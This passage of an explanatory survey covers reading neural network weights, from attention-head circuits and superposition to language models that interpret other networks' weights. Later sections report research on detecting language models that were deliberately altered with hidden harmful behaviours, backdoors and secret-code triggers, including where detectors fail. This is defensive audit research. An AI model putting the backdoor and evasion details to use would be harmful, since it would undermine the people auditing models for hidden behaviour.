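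Suppose the head's value is the first number of the token it attends to, and the head adds −2 times this value to the current token's first number. When it attends to an opening bracket, it adds about −2. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its two numbers by the corresponding numbers in the final list and adding the results. The head therefore raises the score of a closing bracket by about 2 and lowers that of an opening bracket by the same amount. We can tell from the stored weights that the head helps to close brackets.

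We have to multiply the query and key weights because they mean little separately. If we doubled the query weight and halved the key weight, every score would stay the same.

For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the same calculation gives a table of roughly 2.5 billion scores for each head. The table is a good guide only in the first layer, because heads in later layers also respond to what earlier layers have added to the list of numbers. Even in the first layer, the table leaves out the effect of a token's position.

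Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on this. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely. An earlier head stores, at each position, the token that came just before. The induction head finds the position where this stored token is "Mrs" and copies the token at that position, "Dalloway".

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured every possible link of this kind in seven models. For each pair of components, the method multiplies the later one's read matrix by the earlier one's write matrix, then divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. If each component uses a single direction, the result is 1 when the directions line up and 0 when they are at right angles. Mapping all of GPT-2 small took 15 seconds on one graphics card.

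In GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, 55% of head pairs were clearly more strongly connected by the kind of link that induction heads need than randomly oriented directions would be, and 34% were clearly less connected. Untrained models had almost no such pairs. GPT-2 small also had 140,927 pairs of single units above a certain level of alignment, whereas random directions would produce about 14.

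Wang then kept the 1,051 links between heads that stood out most from others of their kind, and used a standard method to sort the heads into groups. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads. Freezing the outputs of all 30 at their average values removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from a repeated sequence of random tokens, compared with about 2% for random groups of the same size. Freezing just the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so Wang had used the weights to find other heads that contribute to copying and that had not been found with behavioural tests.

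Wang drew this map without using any inputs. But researchers find induction heads by running a model, and without knowing which heads those were, nobody could have said what the group of 30 was for. A strong link also shows only that one head could affect another, and it may rarely do so on real text.

A second use of the map gave less convincing results. Wang combined the links to find two directions in each model. Deleting them destroyed between 82% and 96% of the model's copying ability. In the three Pythia models, the deletion also ruined the prediction of ordinary text, so copying may have failed because nearly everything did. Wang also had to run those three models to find out how they represent positions.

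### Superposition

Most of a language model's weights are in its MLP layers, where multiplying weights in this way doesn't give as clear a result. One likely reason is superposition, in which features overlap, as they did when Lindner and colleagues compressed Tracr's networks.

Suppose a layer has two units but needs to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own direction, with the three directions as far apart as possible: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers and adds the results:

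| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Check for A | Check for B | Check for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ReLU turns the negative results into 0, so the next layer gets the correct answer whenever only one feature is present. When two are present, it still detects the right two, but at half strength. When all three are present, it detects nothing. The scheme is therefore worthwhile if the features rarely occur together, as is true of most topics in text.

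A unit in the next layer that checks for B has weights of −0.5 from unit 1 and 0.87 from unit 2. Unit 1 helps represent all three features, so the −0.5 alone does not show that any one feature counts against B. The unit that checks for C has the same weight from unit 1, so a reader needs both weights to tell the two apart. The equivalent in GPT-2 small is 768 weights and a list of the directions that the model uses, and the model's files do not include that list.

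Even with that list, a reader could not tell from the weights alone how much a link matters. The check for B gives −0.5 when A is present, so the weights contain a link from A to B. If A and B never occur together, ReLU always removes this −0.5 and the link has no effect. If they sometimes occur together, the link halves the response to B whenever they do. How often that happens depends on the text and is not stored in the weights.

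### Describing features by their tokens

Researchers often deal with superposition by training a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate an MLP layer. A transcoder has many more units than the layer it imitates, but training keeps nearly all of them inactive on any one input, so each is more likely to stand for a single thing. Each of these units, also called a feature, reads one direction and writes another.

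Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, described such features from these directions. Their method, WeightLens, has three steps:

1. Multiply the direction that a feature reads by the numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and keep the tokens with exceptionally high results. The same calculation with the direction it writes gives the tokens that it makes more likely.
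2. Multiply the direction it reads by the directions that features in earlier layers write, and add the tokens that describe the most strongly linked ones.
3. Run the model on each candidate input token, and keep only those that activate the feature.

Many features had no candidates left after the third step, so the method produced a checked description for only 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These descriptions were usually at least as useful for producing new texts that activate the feature as descriptions a language model had written after seeing such texts. They were worse at covering everything that activates the feature.

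The method fails mostly on features that depend on context. For example, one feature in layer 12 of Gemma responds to things that a text marks as definite or already mentioned, with words such as "this" or "the former". No list of tokens could describe this feature, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues had to trace the model's attention on many texts to find the pattern. Such features were most common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, and descriptions based on activations were poor for them too.

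WeightLens needs no collection of texts of its own, but it still depends on inputs, because training a transcoder takes a large amount of text and the third step runs the model. The third step is needed partly because the second may find accidental links, like the one from A to B above.

### Training with most weights at zero

Another approach is to train a network that has less superposition. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, it is hard for a network to spread a concept across many units.

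They then wrote 20 simple tests with two possible answers each, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each test, they searched for the smallest circuit that could pass it with every other unit fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one unit is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the closing mark.

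Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one square bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, and a second head uses a high average as the signal for a list inside a list. The average falls as the text gets longer, even if the number of brackets stays the same. Two brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the complete model to fail on long lists, and it did. It also made mistakes when they put extra opening brackets in an earlier comment. This is good evidence that they had understood the circuit, because their explanation led them to errors that their original tests did not contain.

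Gao and colleagues used the tests both to find and to check the circuits. They hope readers will eventually be able to start from the connections. The four main parts of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections in total, so somebody could plausibly follow all of them without knowing the task.

For a given total size, models with fewer nonzero weights are less capable at predicting code. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights were both more capable and easier to read, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. They also tried to explain existing dense models by training sparse models to imitate them layer by layer, but the results are only preliminary.

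### Explanations for single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has one explanation across ordinary text. They compared the model's predictions with and without the weight set to zero, and collected the places where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote 100 short Python conditions that might describe those places. For one weight in a model by Gao and colleagues, the best condition was that the current token is `import` or `from`.

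To test a condition, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed the weight everywhere except where the condition held, which should do almost no harm. Then they removed it only where the condition held, which should do nearly all the harm. A condition that held in more than half of all places did not count. They repeated the test on ten samples of new text:

| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
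|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same design, and sparse training made a large difference between them. The first column also shows why explanations need to be tested on new data, since a language model given 100 attempts can find a condition that fits a dense model's weight by luck.

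When other language models wrote the conditions, the rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order. The conditions could refer only to nearby tokens, so the test would miss, for example, a weight that matters when a text mentions a person.

The most detailed case was a unit in the Python model that is active on numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the method found separate conditions for several of them, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Someone who studied only its activations would probably have called it just a number detector.

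Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used inputs to find and check every explanation, and the explanations describe only when a weight matters, not what effect it has. A weight that matters at `import` might make module names more likely or make something else less likely, and its explanation would be the same in either case.

### Splitting matrices into simpler parts

Since single weights in dense models have almost no explanations of this kind, some researchers look for better units to explain. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. There are many ways to do this, even for a very small matrix:

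```
[2 0]   [2 0]   [0 0]
[0 2] = [0 0] + [0 2]

[2 0]   [1 1]   [ 1 -1]
[0 2] = [1 1] + [-1  1]
```

In the first version, one part doubles the first number and the other doubles the second. In the second version, one part responds to the sum of the two numbers and the other to their difference. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first version is simpler, because only one part does anything at a time. If they are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second is simpler for the same reason. The matrix is identical in both cases, so the choice between versions has to depend on the inputs. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) conclude that in real models, too, weights alone do not determine which parts correspond to mechanisms the model uses.

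Parameter decomposition has moved quickly from toy networks to small language models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) recovered known mechanisms in toy models. Later that year, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith applied the method to GPT-2 small and found parts of its weights that correspond to concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, went further and split nearly all the matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into parts. A separate network learns to predict which parts matter for each token, and training favours splits in which few of them do. Any combination of the other parts should then be removable, or able to be weakened, without changing the model's answer. Removing them all at once is too easy a test, because two parts might cancel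 each other out, and then removing only one would change the answer while removing both would not. Training therefore also tries random combinations, and combinations that a search procedure picks to do as much damage as possible.

Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with about 10,000 parts in use, of which 205 mattered for a typical token. The original model's prediction error was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when they weakened the other parts by random amounts, and to about 3.0 when they kept only the parts that mattered. The original model had reached an error of 3.0 after about a tenth of its training, so this loss is larger than it looks. A long enough search could also find supposedly unimportant parts whose removal ruined the predictions.

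Some of the parts are easy to interpret. One pair, a query part and a key part, makes tokens attend to other recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues could see from the weights that the pair interacts most strongly at short distances, but they had to run the model to learn whether each part's activation is usually positive or negative. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. The pair works through several heads at once, so multiplying the matrices of one head at a time, as in the bracket example, would reveal only a piece of it.

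The strict tests also changed Bushnaq and colleagues' view of circuits. Given the text `< u , v`, the model assigns a 55% probability to a closing `>`. When they removed all the parts that seemed unimportant at once, the remaining 14 were enough to predict the bracket. This circuit failed completely when the search procedure chose what to remove. In a larger circuit for the same prediction, one early attention layer seemed to make no difference under the easy test, but removing that layer's parts from the real model cut the probability to 1.5%.

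*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a post with the same title as the paper, says that this casts some doubt on the circuits that most other methods have found. The same doubt may apply to the circuits in sparse models, since Gao and colleagues also replaced everything outside a circuit at once. They did check that removing a circuit harms the model, which rules out the simplest kind of mistake.

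Bushnaq and colleagues also edited by hand one part that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in `:)`. They changed the direction it writes so that the model would predict the letter o, as in the surprised face `:o`. The edit worked, but it had more side effects than ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples, and they admit that they chose a convenient case. But they worked out the change from their interpretation of the part, without training the model on any examples of the new behaviour.

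Their announcement, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) in May 2026, described the approach as more or less ready for use on models that people care about. In September, Cao and colleagues published results suggesting that this was optimistic. A language model had to pick the odd one out of five texts, four on which one part was active and one from a different part. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

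| Model | Method of Bushnaq and colleagues | Method of Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues designed the winning method. They tested a single matrix in each model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had split a whole model at once. The older method might do better with more tuning, but its scores on the two larger models are so close to chance that they are hard to dismiss.

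The newer method relies even more on activations. It learns features in the model's activations and weight parts at the same time, and pairs each part with one feature, so the part is in use only when the feature is active. The parts must also reproduce the matrix's output, which gives a more direct training signal than the model's final predictions. In one MLP layer of GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found a part that is active on text about NBC, ABC and Fox. This part connects most strongly to a part in the layer's second matrix that is active on news in general. The layer seems to turn information about particular broadcasters into a broader topic.

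All of these decomposition methods use inputs both to find the parts and to check them. The parts are still parts of the weights, and researchers can remove or change them in the weights. But someone who had only the weights file and didn't know what kind of text the model was for could not use any of these methods in their current form.

### Predicting accuracy from weight statistics

One kind of prediction from weights works very well without any interpretation. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small image classifiers on four sets of images, with widely varying training settings. Each classifier had 4,970 weights. The researchers measured how accurate each one was, then trained a predictor to estimate the accuracy from the weights. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing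 the average, the best predictors scored as follows for one set of images:

| Information given to the predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| 7 statistics of the whole network | 0.914 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.970 |
| 56 statistics, calculated layer by layer | 0.984 |

The 56 statistics describe the weights and biases separately for each of the four layers, using the mean, the variance and five percentiles, including the minimum and maximum. They worked better than the complete list of weights, probably because they made the relevant patterns easier to learn. A predictor trained on these small networks could also rank much larger ones fairly well, and could rank networks trained on images it had no information about.

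Once trained, the predictor estimates a network's accuracy without running it. However, Unterthiner and colleagues trained it on thousands of networks whose accuracy they had measured by running them. The task was also easier than it sounds, because part of it was recognising the many classifiers that were no better than guessing.

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the early work that treated trained networks as data. Later methods in the field account for swaps of hidden units.

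Nobody can tell from the 56 statistics what a network has learned to recognise. Shuffling each layer's weights among themselves, and its biases among themselves, would leave every mean, variance and percentile unchanged. The predictor would therefore give the same estimate, but the network would almost certainly no longer recognise anything.

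## Language models that read other networks' weights

Given a list of a network's weights, some language models can get information that depends on the order of the weights. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network as text and asked which game the network plays. Astra had no tools and could not run the network. It correctly answered Breakout, with 99% confidence.

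This MIT group also had Astra write a Breakout network. Its post appeared on 2 November 2026, and replications and objections followed within days.

### What Astra could use

The post describes eight experiments, which gave Astra very different amounts of help. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorted them by the strength of their evidence. In two of them Astra wrote new networks, and the other six involved existing ones:

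| Task | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game that each of four networks plays | numbers only | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape that each of three image generators draws | numbers only | 3 of 3 right |
| Repair a network that never got a car over a ramp | numbers only | success in all 1,024 test runs |
| Name the training language of three small language models | weights and Python | 6 of 6 right |
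| Pick the more sycophantic of two language models | weights and Python | failed 4 of 4 times |
| The same, with attention patterns on texts that Astra chose | running state as well | 3 of 3 right |
| Make a small language model better at maths | weights, Python and a limited number of runs | 7.9% correct before, 48.1% after |

The first two rows contain only seven correct answers. The image generators were also easy to read. Their last layer connects hidden units directly to pixels, so its weights are almost pictures. Maier points out that Astra still drew outlines where the generators draw filled shapes.

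For the small language models, Takehi and colleagues removed the layers that connect to letters. Astra named the right language each time, but with confidence between 48% and 62%. It did better at finding the attention heads that copy earlier text. It multiplied attention matrices, as human researchers do, and found exactly the heads that were identified by testing the running models.

The sycophancy test is the closest to a direct comparison of stored and running state. Astra failed with the weights alone and succeeded once it had access to the models' attention on real text, but its three correct answers out of three would happen by chance one time in eight.

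The maths result attracted the most attention. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often gets stuck repeating the same few lines, and 93% of its answers were cut off by a length limit. Astra reduced that share to 33% by changing 0.016% of the weights. Barry (2026) explains in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that the model's activations shift in a consistent direction during a loop, and that Astra edited two layers to push them the other way. Astra found much of this edit by trial and error on the running model, which took about eight hours and 28 runs. Barry did the same job in a couple of minutes and changed an eighth as many weights, using a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values under a set of constraints.

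The software developer Matthew Honnibal called the post misleading because it treats work with and without code as a single ability (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*). But Takehi and colleagues published complete logs of every experiment, and Maier needed those logs to sort the results.

### The first layer as a map

The game networks all receive a ten-by-ten board in five channels. One channel marks the player's position, three mark moving objects, targets and obstacles, and the fifth holds the previous frame. The prompt to Astra described what each channel held. Each of the 500 inputs connects to 32 hidden units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are in the first layer.

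Goworek and colleagues explain why those weights form a map of the board. During training, the change to a weight is proportional to the input that it multiplies. In Breakout the paddle moves only along the bottom row, so every other cell in the player's channel is always 0. The weights from those cells never change and keep their small starting values, while the weights from the bottom row grow. Anyone can draw the map by calculating the overall size of the 32 weights that leave each cell. The player's channel alone gives away a lot:

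| Game | Where the weights in the player's channel are large |
|---|---|
| Breakout | along the bottom row |
| Pong | in one column |
| Pac-Man | along the corridors of a maze |
| Freeway | in a vertical band up the middle |

Sean Goedecke, another critic of the post, drew such maps with a few lines of code. A person can therefore read much of this layer without a language model.

Goworek and colleagues repeated the game test three times for each network. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both got 12 out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than guessing. Shuffling doesn't change the weights' average or spread, so the models must have used the weights' positions and could not have relied on general knowledge of games.

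A few correct answers can make a model seem more reliable than it is. Willison reported that Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, could also interpret weights. Goworek and colleagues showed it each network 33 times, and it named the right game 38% of the time, compared with 15% for shuffled weights. This suggests that the model gets some information from the weights, but not enough to identify the game reliably.

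The researchers then trained networks on three games that the original tests did not include, and asked Astra about each network three times. Astra mostly recovered where things were on the board and missed how the game worked:

| Game | What Astra found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where the player hits a mole by choosing "do nothing" | nine holes in a three-by-three grid, some of them dangerous | that "do nothing" hits the mole |
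| An asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets | moving hazards and a goal on the bottom row | that the ship fires the hazards |
| A shooter stuck on the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire shots | a player that never leaves its row | in two of three attempts, that "up" and "down" fire |

An earlier Whac-A-Mole network was trained for much less time and never used three of the holes. Astra left out the same three holes and described the game as a treasure hunt, which is good evidence that it was reading the layout rather than guessing it from a familiar game. The names it gave games were less reliable than its descriptions. It called the asteroid game Frogger all three times, although its description of moving down through hazards to a moving target was nearly exact.

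Some of what Astra missed may not be in the weights. A network can learn to dodge bullets without storing anything about where they come from. But a good Whac-A-Mole network must favour "do nothing" when the player is standing on a mole, since otherwise it would never score. A reader can find this only by following a combination of two inputs through both hidden layers. Astra instead inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them, and that the network avoids "do nothing", the action with the lowest bias.

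Astra worked out a rule of this kind only once, in one of its three attempts at the shooter. It found that the player never leaves the middle row, yet the weights for "up" and "down" are strong and specialised. It inferred that these actions do something other than move the player, and described a shooting gallery with targets above and below. It gave this answer 64% confidence.

These networks came from training. The same two models had decompiled Astra's own Breakout network exactly, but that network followed a written plan and used very few of its weights.

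### Altered language models

Takehi and colleagues suggested that language models might find hidden problems in other models without running them, but did not test the idea. Goworek and colleagues tested it on small language models that they had deliberately altered. Astra could open the weights as text files but could not run any code, and it had to identify the bad one of two candidates. Some candidates were whole models, and others were adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves.

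| What Astra had to pick out | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A model altered throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| A model altered by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that gives a model a malicious personality | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a hidden harmful behaviour | 30 of 64 |

The second result is weak, because guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time. The third is better than guessing, but all 32 cases used the same four adapters. The fourth is no better than guessing.

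Astra never correctly described what an altered model or adapter would do, even when it picked the right one. It could have picked correctly just by noticing that one file looked unusual. Outside an experiment, an auditor would rarely know in advance that exactly one of two files was bad, and might not have a clean file for comparison.

### Reordered labels

Even a correct description of a network may come partly from the language model's general knowledge. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude received every weight as text, but had no tools and was not given the names of the dataset or its classes.

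One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs in ten classes. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Claude named the dataset with 90% confidence and cited real evidence from the last layer, where several hidden units had weights of one sign to all four vehicle outputs and of the opposite sign to all six animal outputs.

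Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 and renumbered the labels to match. The network was just as accurate as before. Claude found the group at its new position but still named the outputs in the standard order:

| Output | What it recognised after the change | Its name in the standard order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | airplanes | bird |
| 4 | automobiles | deer |
| 5 | ships | dog |
| 7 | trucks | horse |

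Claude interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all nine wrong. It noted that "cat" and "dog" did not behave as a similar pair should and counted this as evidence against CIFAR-10, but its confidence fell only to 72%. It did not consider that someone might have changed the order.

The test separates two sources of information that a correct answer combines. The grouping of the outputs is in the weights, so Claude could find it wherever Ahmed put it. The class names are not in the weights, and Claude supplied them from its memory of a famous dataset. With the usual order, this method correctly named all ten outputs of two classifiers, which could easily have looked like a complete reading. In one of those sessions Claude wrote: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

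A more thorough reader might have recovered some of the meaning. An output that recognises airplanes must depend on features typical of airplane pictures, and that dependence runs from the pixels through the middle layers to the output. Claude reported that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the ones between. Ahmed admits that nobody could easily follow 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply, and ran the reordered test only once. The result shows how Claude reached its answer under these conditions, and Claude might do better with a calculator.

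Claude made similar mistakes with the other classifiers. One recognised six types of land in satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude described it, with 70% confidence, as a classifier of animal photographs. Claude had correctly found a green feature connected to output 4, but concluded that the output meant "frog" when it meant trees.

Claude was much better at working out how training had gone. For example, it correctly inferred from a stored running average that one network had stopped training after only three updates. This average starts at 1 and keeps nine-tenths of its old value at each update, so after three updates 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of the starting value remains. The stored numbers were close to that.

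Another of Claude's inferences was only partly sound. A classifier of handwritten Japanese characters had three colour channels, but its images were grey, so all three channels held the same numbers. Identical inputs produce identical weight changes during training, so any difference between the channels' weights must date from before training. The starting weights in these networks lay between −0.19 and 0.19, so with grey images the difference could be at most about 0.38. Claude found no larger difference and correctly concluded that the images were grey. However, two classifiers that Ahmed had trained on colour photographs of fast food passed the same check, so passing it does not prove that the images are grey. Claude then mistook the Japanese characters for MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits.

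### Training a model to read weights

Astra and Claude were general-purpose models with, as far as outsiders know, no special training in reading weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a smaller language model to take weights as input. Its targets were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights each. The language model received each row of a weight matrix as if it were a token, labelled with the matrix it came from. The targets kept changing, so the language model could not memorise them.

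Kabra and colleagues first taught the language model to multiply a weight matrix by a list of activations. Accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of guessing, for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to about 92%. They next asked the model to compute a whole MLP layer in one go and predict the target network's answer, and accuracy got stuck at 45%.

The cause was a shortcut that often let the language model answer correctly without reading the weights it was supposed to read. A transformer layer adds its result to the numbers it receives, and the addition is often too small to change which number is largest. For example, if the layer receives 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3 and adds −0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4, so the first number is still the largest. Kabra and colleagues found that someone looking only at the numbers that enter the layer could be right 45.1% of the time. The language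 model had apparently learned to rely on those numbers and ignore the weights.

They fixed this by splitting up the calculation. The language model did one multiplication by a weight matrix at a time, five for each input to the target. Ordinary code did everything in between, such as adding the biases and applying the nonlinear functions. This system predicted the answers of new targets with 99% accuracy.

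Kabra and colleagues then trained another version to answer 17 questions about a target's weights, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?", without being given an input for the target. They had deliberately introduced faults into the training targets, including noisy weights and units that do nothing. None had a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. The researchers tested whether the answers would still reveal backdoors.

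Each score below is the probability that a random target with a backdoor looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows the scores for a simple formula based on the sizes of certain attention weights.

| Type of backdoor | Language model | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Trained to look normal to statistical tests | 0.82 | 0.80 |
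| Faint | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Mostly outside the attention layer | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The formula did slightly better than the language model on the standard type, but it was no better than guessing on the last two. The language model scored above 0.7 on all four. In a separate test with only the standard type, it scored 0.93. It detected 94% of the backdoors but also flagged 20% of the clean models. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than one in twenty of the models it flagged would have one.

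The language model's answers indicate that a target's weights look unusual, but not which input triggers the backdoor or what the target does in response. Kabra and colleagues also did not compare the model with a smaller detector trained on the same faults, so it is unclear whether a language model is necessary.

### Simulation and reading

In the 99% result, the system ran the network rather than reading it statically. It predicted the network's answer from its weights one input at a time, by carrying out the network's own multiplications in order. Simulating a network counts as running it, even if the processor is a language model that makes occasional mistakes. Someone who works through the exclusive-or network with pencil and paper for the inputs 1 and 0 is running it too. By contrast, the three formulas for that network cover every input, so nobody has to choose an input first.

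Kabra and colleagues found some evidence that the two skills differ. Their question-answering version scored 0.73 across all four types of backdoor when they started it from the trained simulator, and 0.81 when they started it without that training. The simulator's training improved results on standard backdoors but worsened them on the others.

WeightBench, the test by Marasini and colleagues, has to distinguish reading a network from running it, because ten of its tasks forbid runs. In these tasks a model must, for example, find the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, or work out what extra training taught a network by comparing its weights before and after. Marasini and colleagues enforce the rule by tracking what each calculation does. Their software flags any calculation that multiplies activations by weights, applies a nonlinear function, and then multiplies the result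 by more weights. A limit on the amount of calculation would not have enforced the rule, since some legitimate analyses of weights need more arithmetic than a run does.

They do allow calculations with ranges, which come close to running the network. Suppose both inputs to the exclusive-or network are between 0 and 1. Then h1 is between 0 and 2, and h2 is between 0 and 1, so the output, h1 − 2·h2, must be between −2 and 2. These limits are correct but loose, because the output actually stays between 0 and 1. The calculation goes through the layers in order, as a run would, but its conclusion holds for infinitely many inputs.

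On the ten reading tasks, scored from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74, and DeepSeek v4-flash averaged 0.47. These figures may be too low, because a run that set off an alarm counted as 0 until a person reviewed it. Other tasks asked whether a model lacked a skill or had it but could not use it. On those, Opus scored about 0.49, roughly the level of guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26.

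Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, had models report on changes to their own weights. They made 4,760 small changes to a language model, each of which made it bring up one particular topic, but only after a secret code. They then trained a single adapter to make any of these changed models name its topic when asked. In a second experiment, each change came from a set of invented news stories, and the adapter had to produce the headline behind them. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the averages on changes that the adapters had not seen were:

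| Changed model | Topic adapter | Headline adapter | No adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topic | 4.76 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| News stories | 1.25 | 4.22 | 1.00 |

Each adapter did very well on its own kind of change and was nearly useless on the other. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters found none of the 100 test codes for any of five models. This may be a harder problem. They compare it to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled form of its input matches a stored value. A reader can see immediately that the program can print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so can be practically impossible.

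This method is not static reading either, because the changed model has to run to answer the question and the adapter never receives the changed weights as data. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter responds mainly to the weights or to the activations they produce.

### The word "natively"

Takehi and colleagues claim in their post's title that language models can "natively" read and write weights. If "natively" means "without tools", the claim is true of the game and shape tests, but Goworek and colleagues note that all the experiments on language models used Python. The word could also suggest an insight into networks that people lack, and critics have mostly attacked this second meaning. Maier observes that Astra found the copying heads by a method that human researchers had already published. Goedecke argues that Astra's repair of Qwen followed the same steps a human researcher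 would take. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, calls the work a cool paper but describes what Astra did as old-school interpretability research, done surprisingly well.

The ability is nevertheless new. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, gave the same answer, Freeway, for 19 of 20 game networks. Opus 5, from July 2026, was right about 28 of 29 networks. Goworek and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from later stages of training, perhaps practice on long coding tasks. They reason that the underlying model had probably not changed, because the newer models split text into tokens the same way as their predecessors. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez gives a simpler explanation, that Astra had probably learned from earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. Both explanations could be true, but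 only the companies that trained the models could check them.

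## Symbolic structure in the running state of networks

Even a complete reading of a language model's weights might not settle whether the model passes Fodor and Pylyshyn's test. The test concerns representations with parts, and a network represents a particular sentence only in its activations while processing that sentence, so that is where to look for the parts. Researchers have had a precise proposal for what they might find there since about 1990, and in 2026 some researchers found the proposed structure, at least approximately, in large language models.

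### The binding problem

Researchers often describe a network's activations for a sentence as roughly the sum of its concepts' vectors, where each concept has its own vector, or list of numbers. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2), the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1) and the vector for "chase" is (0, 1). Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both give (4, 4), so the sum alone is not enough to determine who is chasing whom.

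Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network must bind each word to its position. It arises wherever order matters. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give the examples of 4 − 7 versus 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" versus "if Q, then P".

A network could have a separate vector for every pairing of a word with a position, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. But a model with 50,000 words and 20 positions would then need a million vectors, and cats-as-subject would have no more in common with cats-as-object than with any other pairing. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same objection to "John-agent". A network could instead give each position its own units, but this works only for as many positions as the designer provides. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English, took in seven letters at a time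 and had a separate pool of input units for each position.

### A worked example

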